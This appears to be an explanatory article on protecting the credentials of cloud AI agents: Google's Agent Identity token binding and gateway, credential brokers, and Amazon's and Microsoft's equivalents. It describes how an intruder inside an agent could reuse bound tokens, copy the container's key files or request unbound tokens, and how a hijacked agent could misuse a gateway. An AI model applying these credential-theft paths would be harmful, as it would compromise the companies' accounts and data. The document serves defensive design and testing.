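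Google made Agent Identity generally available on 22 April 2026, according to Google Cloud's release notes. Agent Gateway followed on 18 June. On 31 August, Google released detailed access policies for the gateway, along with the mTLS and DPoP checks that support them.

Agent Identity is still not the default. A developer has to select it when creating an agent, and Google Cloud notes that agents without it run under a service agent or service account.

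Google's instructions describe making this choice only when creating an agent, so a company that wants to protect an existing agent will probably have to create a new one. An administrator can create the identity and set its permissions before the developer adds the agent's code.

### Can a thief still use the credentials?

Google calls stolen credentials "un-replayable" under its default policy. That reasonably describes a bound token stolen without its key, but some attackers can get more than the token.

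An intruder whose code runs inside the agent can use the token without moving it. The code can send requests with the agent's own certificate and pass the results out through any connection the agent has. If the order agent may read one bucket, so can the intruder. Google Cloud's recommended roles for agent identities include one for reading stored files, so companies still need to grant that role on single buckets rather than on the whole project.

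Binding does make such an attack harder. The intruder has to keep code running in the agent, rather than work from another machine, and get the data past any limits on the agent's network traffic.

#### Copying the private key

An intruder may also be able to copy the key. Google Cloud's *Authenticate your AI agents* shows that an agent on Cloud Run, Google's service for running containers, can find its certificate and private key in files inside its own container. Malicious code running with the agent's access could read those files as well as the token. An intruder with all three could presumably pass the mutual TLS check from another machine.

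That access would last only until the token expired, because the thief could not get another from outside the container.

Google could prevent this by also checking where a request comes from. In April 2026, Google Cloud listed network address and location among the signals that Context-Aware Access evaluates for agents, but it did not say whether the default policy uses them to reject a stolen key. The gateway may offer better protection, because the key that signs its DPoP proofs does not appear to be in the agent's container.

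#### Tokens that nobody bound

Google's guide to token types describes binding as optional when an agent requests a token. Google's software libraries can request a bound token automatically, but an attacker's code could request an unbound one.

Google probably rejects ordinary tokens too. It tells developers who need to put a token directly into a request that they can opt out of the default policy, which suggests that the policy would otherwise block the request. But customers opt out by setting an environment variable, which software inside the container can read, and Google does not explain how its servers detect that setting. If only the agent's own software applies the setting, an intruder could ignore it.

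Other customers may opt out because several agents need to share a token, or because an agent keeps receiving 401 errors. The second reason is more worrying, because a developer trying to get an agent working may turn off the protection without finding out what caused the errors. Google warns that opting out makes the agent's tokens vulnerable to theft and replay, and strongly discourages it.

A company should therefore check this setting on every agent and limit who can change it. The permission to update an agent, which Shparaga and Hasson used in their attack, might also let someone turn off the binding.

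Calls between agents need a separate check. An agent on Cloud Run can call another agent with an identity token, which names the service it is for. These tokens are unbound by default, although Google's Python library requests bound ones when a certificate is available. A thief who copied an unbound token that the order agent uses to call the invoice agent could call the invoice agent but could not use the token to open a storage bucket.

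#### The lack of independent tests

XM Cyber and Unit 42 both attacked service agents. No outside researcher appears to have published a test of Agent Identity's binding, so the evidence that the binding works comes from Google's documentation.

A company can test one of its own agents by using the agent's tokens on another machine to try to read a harmless file. It should try a bound token alone, then the same token with the certificate and key, and finally a token requested without binding. Based on Google's documentation, only the first attempt is clearly expected to fail.

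### Secrets for outside services

Binding protects a token only if the issuer ties it to a key and the receiving service checks for that key on every request. Posta (2026), in *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents*, points out that most outside services do not check. Access tokens for the code-hosting site GitHub and ordinary API keys work for anyone who has them. If the order agent holds an API key for the delivery company's tracking service, a thief who steals it can use it from a laptop, even if the agent has an agent identity.

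A credential broker keeps such secrets in a vault. Hartman's draft, which was valid until 30 September 2026, describes three designs:

- **Gateway:** the agent sends its request without the real secret. The broker adds the secret, forwards the request and returns the answer.
- **Short-lived token:** the broker uses the real secret to obtain a temporary token with narrow permissions, and gives the agent that token.
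- **Scheduled revocation:** the broker gives the agent the real secret and arranges to revoke it when the task ends or a time limit passes.

Hartman considers scheduled revocation the weakest design and advises against it for new systems. The design also depends on how quickly the outside service can revoke a key. In Leon's experiment, deleting a Google API key took a median of 16 minutes to take effect. At that speed, a thief could use a key for about 17 minutes if the broker deleted it one minute after handing it over.

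#### Tokens or a gateway

Hartman prefers short-lived tokens where the outside service supports them, because the agent can then call the service directly rather than through a gateway. A gateway delays every call, and if it fails, all the agents that depend on it lose access. It also has to process the requests and responses of every service it handles.

Posta argues that most companies should use a gateway first, because an agent with a short-lived token still holds something worth stealing and many services cannot check whether the token is bound. His company sells such a gateway, so he has a financial interest in this advice. But he is right that when a service accepts only a long-lived key, a gateway is the only one of the three designs that keeps the key from the agent. Hartman also uses a gateway for services that do not support DPoP. The case for a gateway is weaker for Google's own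 services, which can issue and check bound tokens.

Some services require the user's consent before they issue a token. In the system Posta describes, an agent's first call to GitHub fails and returns a link. The user opens it in a browser and gives permission, and the gateway stores the resulting tokens under that user's identity. On later calls, the gateway adds the token for the user making the request, so one user's request doesn't run with another user's access.

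#### Misuse without theft

A gateway prevents an intruder from copying a key, but the intruder can still use it through the gateway. An intruder who controlled the order agent could request the details of every parcel, and the gateway would add the tracking key to each request. Without rules about which requests to allow, the gateway would be a confused deputy.

Hartman assigns those decisions to a component that has no access to secrets and has a separate component deliver the secrets without making any decisions, so an attacker who breaks into one does not gain control of both. Routine requests go through automatically. Unusual ones wait for a person's approval, and the most dangerous also require that person to complete a second identity check.

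The agent has to state why it needs access, but this reason is only a record for later investigation and does not affect the decision. This is sensible, because a hijacked agent could easily write a convincing explanation.

#### The vault as a target

A broker also collects many secrets in one place. If 20 agents each hold one key, an intruder in one agent gets one key. If the keys are moved behind a gateway, that intruder gets none, but someone who breaks into the gateway may get all 20.

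In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, a gateway that companies use to send requests to AI models and that can hold keys for dozens of providers. A program hidden in its software packages stole credentials from machines running the affected versions. Hartman cites an estimate that they stole more than 300 gigabytes of compressed credentials, affecting about 500,000 corporate identities.

Hartman and Posta both call the broker a high-value target. Hartman wants the delivery component to have no command line and only limited network access, and to erase each secret from memory after using it. Posta proposes encrypting the stored secrets and requiring a separate service to approve each decryption, so someone who copied the database could not read them.

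### Google's auth manager and gateway

In November 2025, agents following Google's instructions fetched passwords and keys for outside services from Secret Manager. In April 2026, Google previewed Agent Identity auth manager, which stores API keys, application passwords and users' tokens, and handles sign-in and consent. The agent uses its own identity to request a credential, and the customer can control which agents may use each credential.

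This keeps secrets out of the agent's source code, but the running agent still receives them. Google Cloud explains that auth manager usually returns the key or token to the agent, which attaches it to the request. Google's Agent Development Kit does this automatically, according to Google Cloud's *Authenticate using API key with auth manager*. An intruder who can run code in the agent can presumably obtain the same credentials.

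In September 2026, a Google Cloud overview described a stronger arrangement for users' credentials. With Agent Gateway and Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI product for workplaces, auth manager encrypted the credential and only the gateway decrypted it, so the agent could "never access the raw credential". The overview did not extend this protection to API keys that an agent uses on its own authority. By late November, the overview no longer included this description, so it is unclear whether the protection still applies.

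The gateway can also restrict what an intruder does from inside the agent. The access policies that Google released in August can allow or deny requests based on the tool, request type or web address, and can limit an agent to tools that only read data. Companies can test a policy without blocking anything before they enforce it.

To cut off an agent's access to an outside service, an administrator can disable the relevant auth provider, which is the stored configuration for that service. Google Cloud's *Manage Agent Identity auth providers* notes that deleting the provider has the same effect, but that the administrator can restore it within 30 days. Neither step cancels a key that a thief has already copied, so the company must still cancel the key with the outside service.

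Auth manager serves agents on Google's platform. Descope, which sells a competing broker, argues that companies with agents on several platforms need one vault for all of them. A shared vault would save work when a company has to replace a secret that several agents use, but anyone who broke into it could reach more secrets.

### Amazon's AgentCore Identity

Amazon's equivalent, AgentCore Identity, has a vault for users' access tokens. AWS stores API keys in Secrets Manager, its general store for passwords and keys.

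Storing secrets this way gives little protection if someone steals the credentials of a role that can read them, as Zenity's researchers did. The company then has to deny the role all access and cancel the stolen keys and users' tokens with the services that issued them.

### Microsoft's Entra Agent ID

Microsoft gives an agent on its Foundry platform an identity in Entra ID, its system for managing accounts. The identity is a service principal, Microsoft's term for an account that software uses, and administrators assign permissions to it directly. A separate object, called a blueprint, governs a class of agent identities.

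Microsoft's tokens specify the service they are for. A token for the database service Cosmos DB fails at Key Vault, Microsoft's store for passwords and keys, even if the agent has permission to use both. This limits what a thief can do with a single copied token, but an intruder running code inside the agent could presumably request a Key Vault token too.

Microsoft's *Google Cloud Federation* describes how an agent running on Google Cloud could get a Microsoft token in a research system. The agent's software first exchanges an identity token from Google for one belonging to the blueprint, then exchanges that for a token belonging to the individual agent. The software can prove its identity without storing a long-lived Microsoft password that an attacker could steal. But a thief who copied the final token could use it elsewhere until it expired, unless Microsoft also bound it to a private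 key.

An administrator can remove one agent identity's permissions without affecting others. Microsoft also uses blueprints for operations such as creating and retiring identities. In the research system, the trust in Google's tokens belongs to the blueprint. Removing that trust would presumably stop every agent of that class from getting new tokens, which would help if the attacker had planted the same malicious tool in all of them. It would not necessarily cancel tokens they already had.
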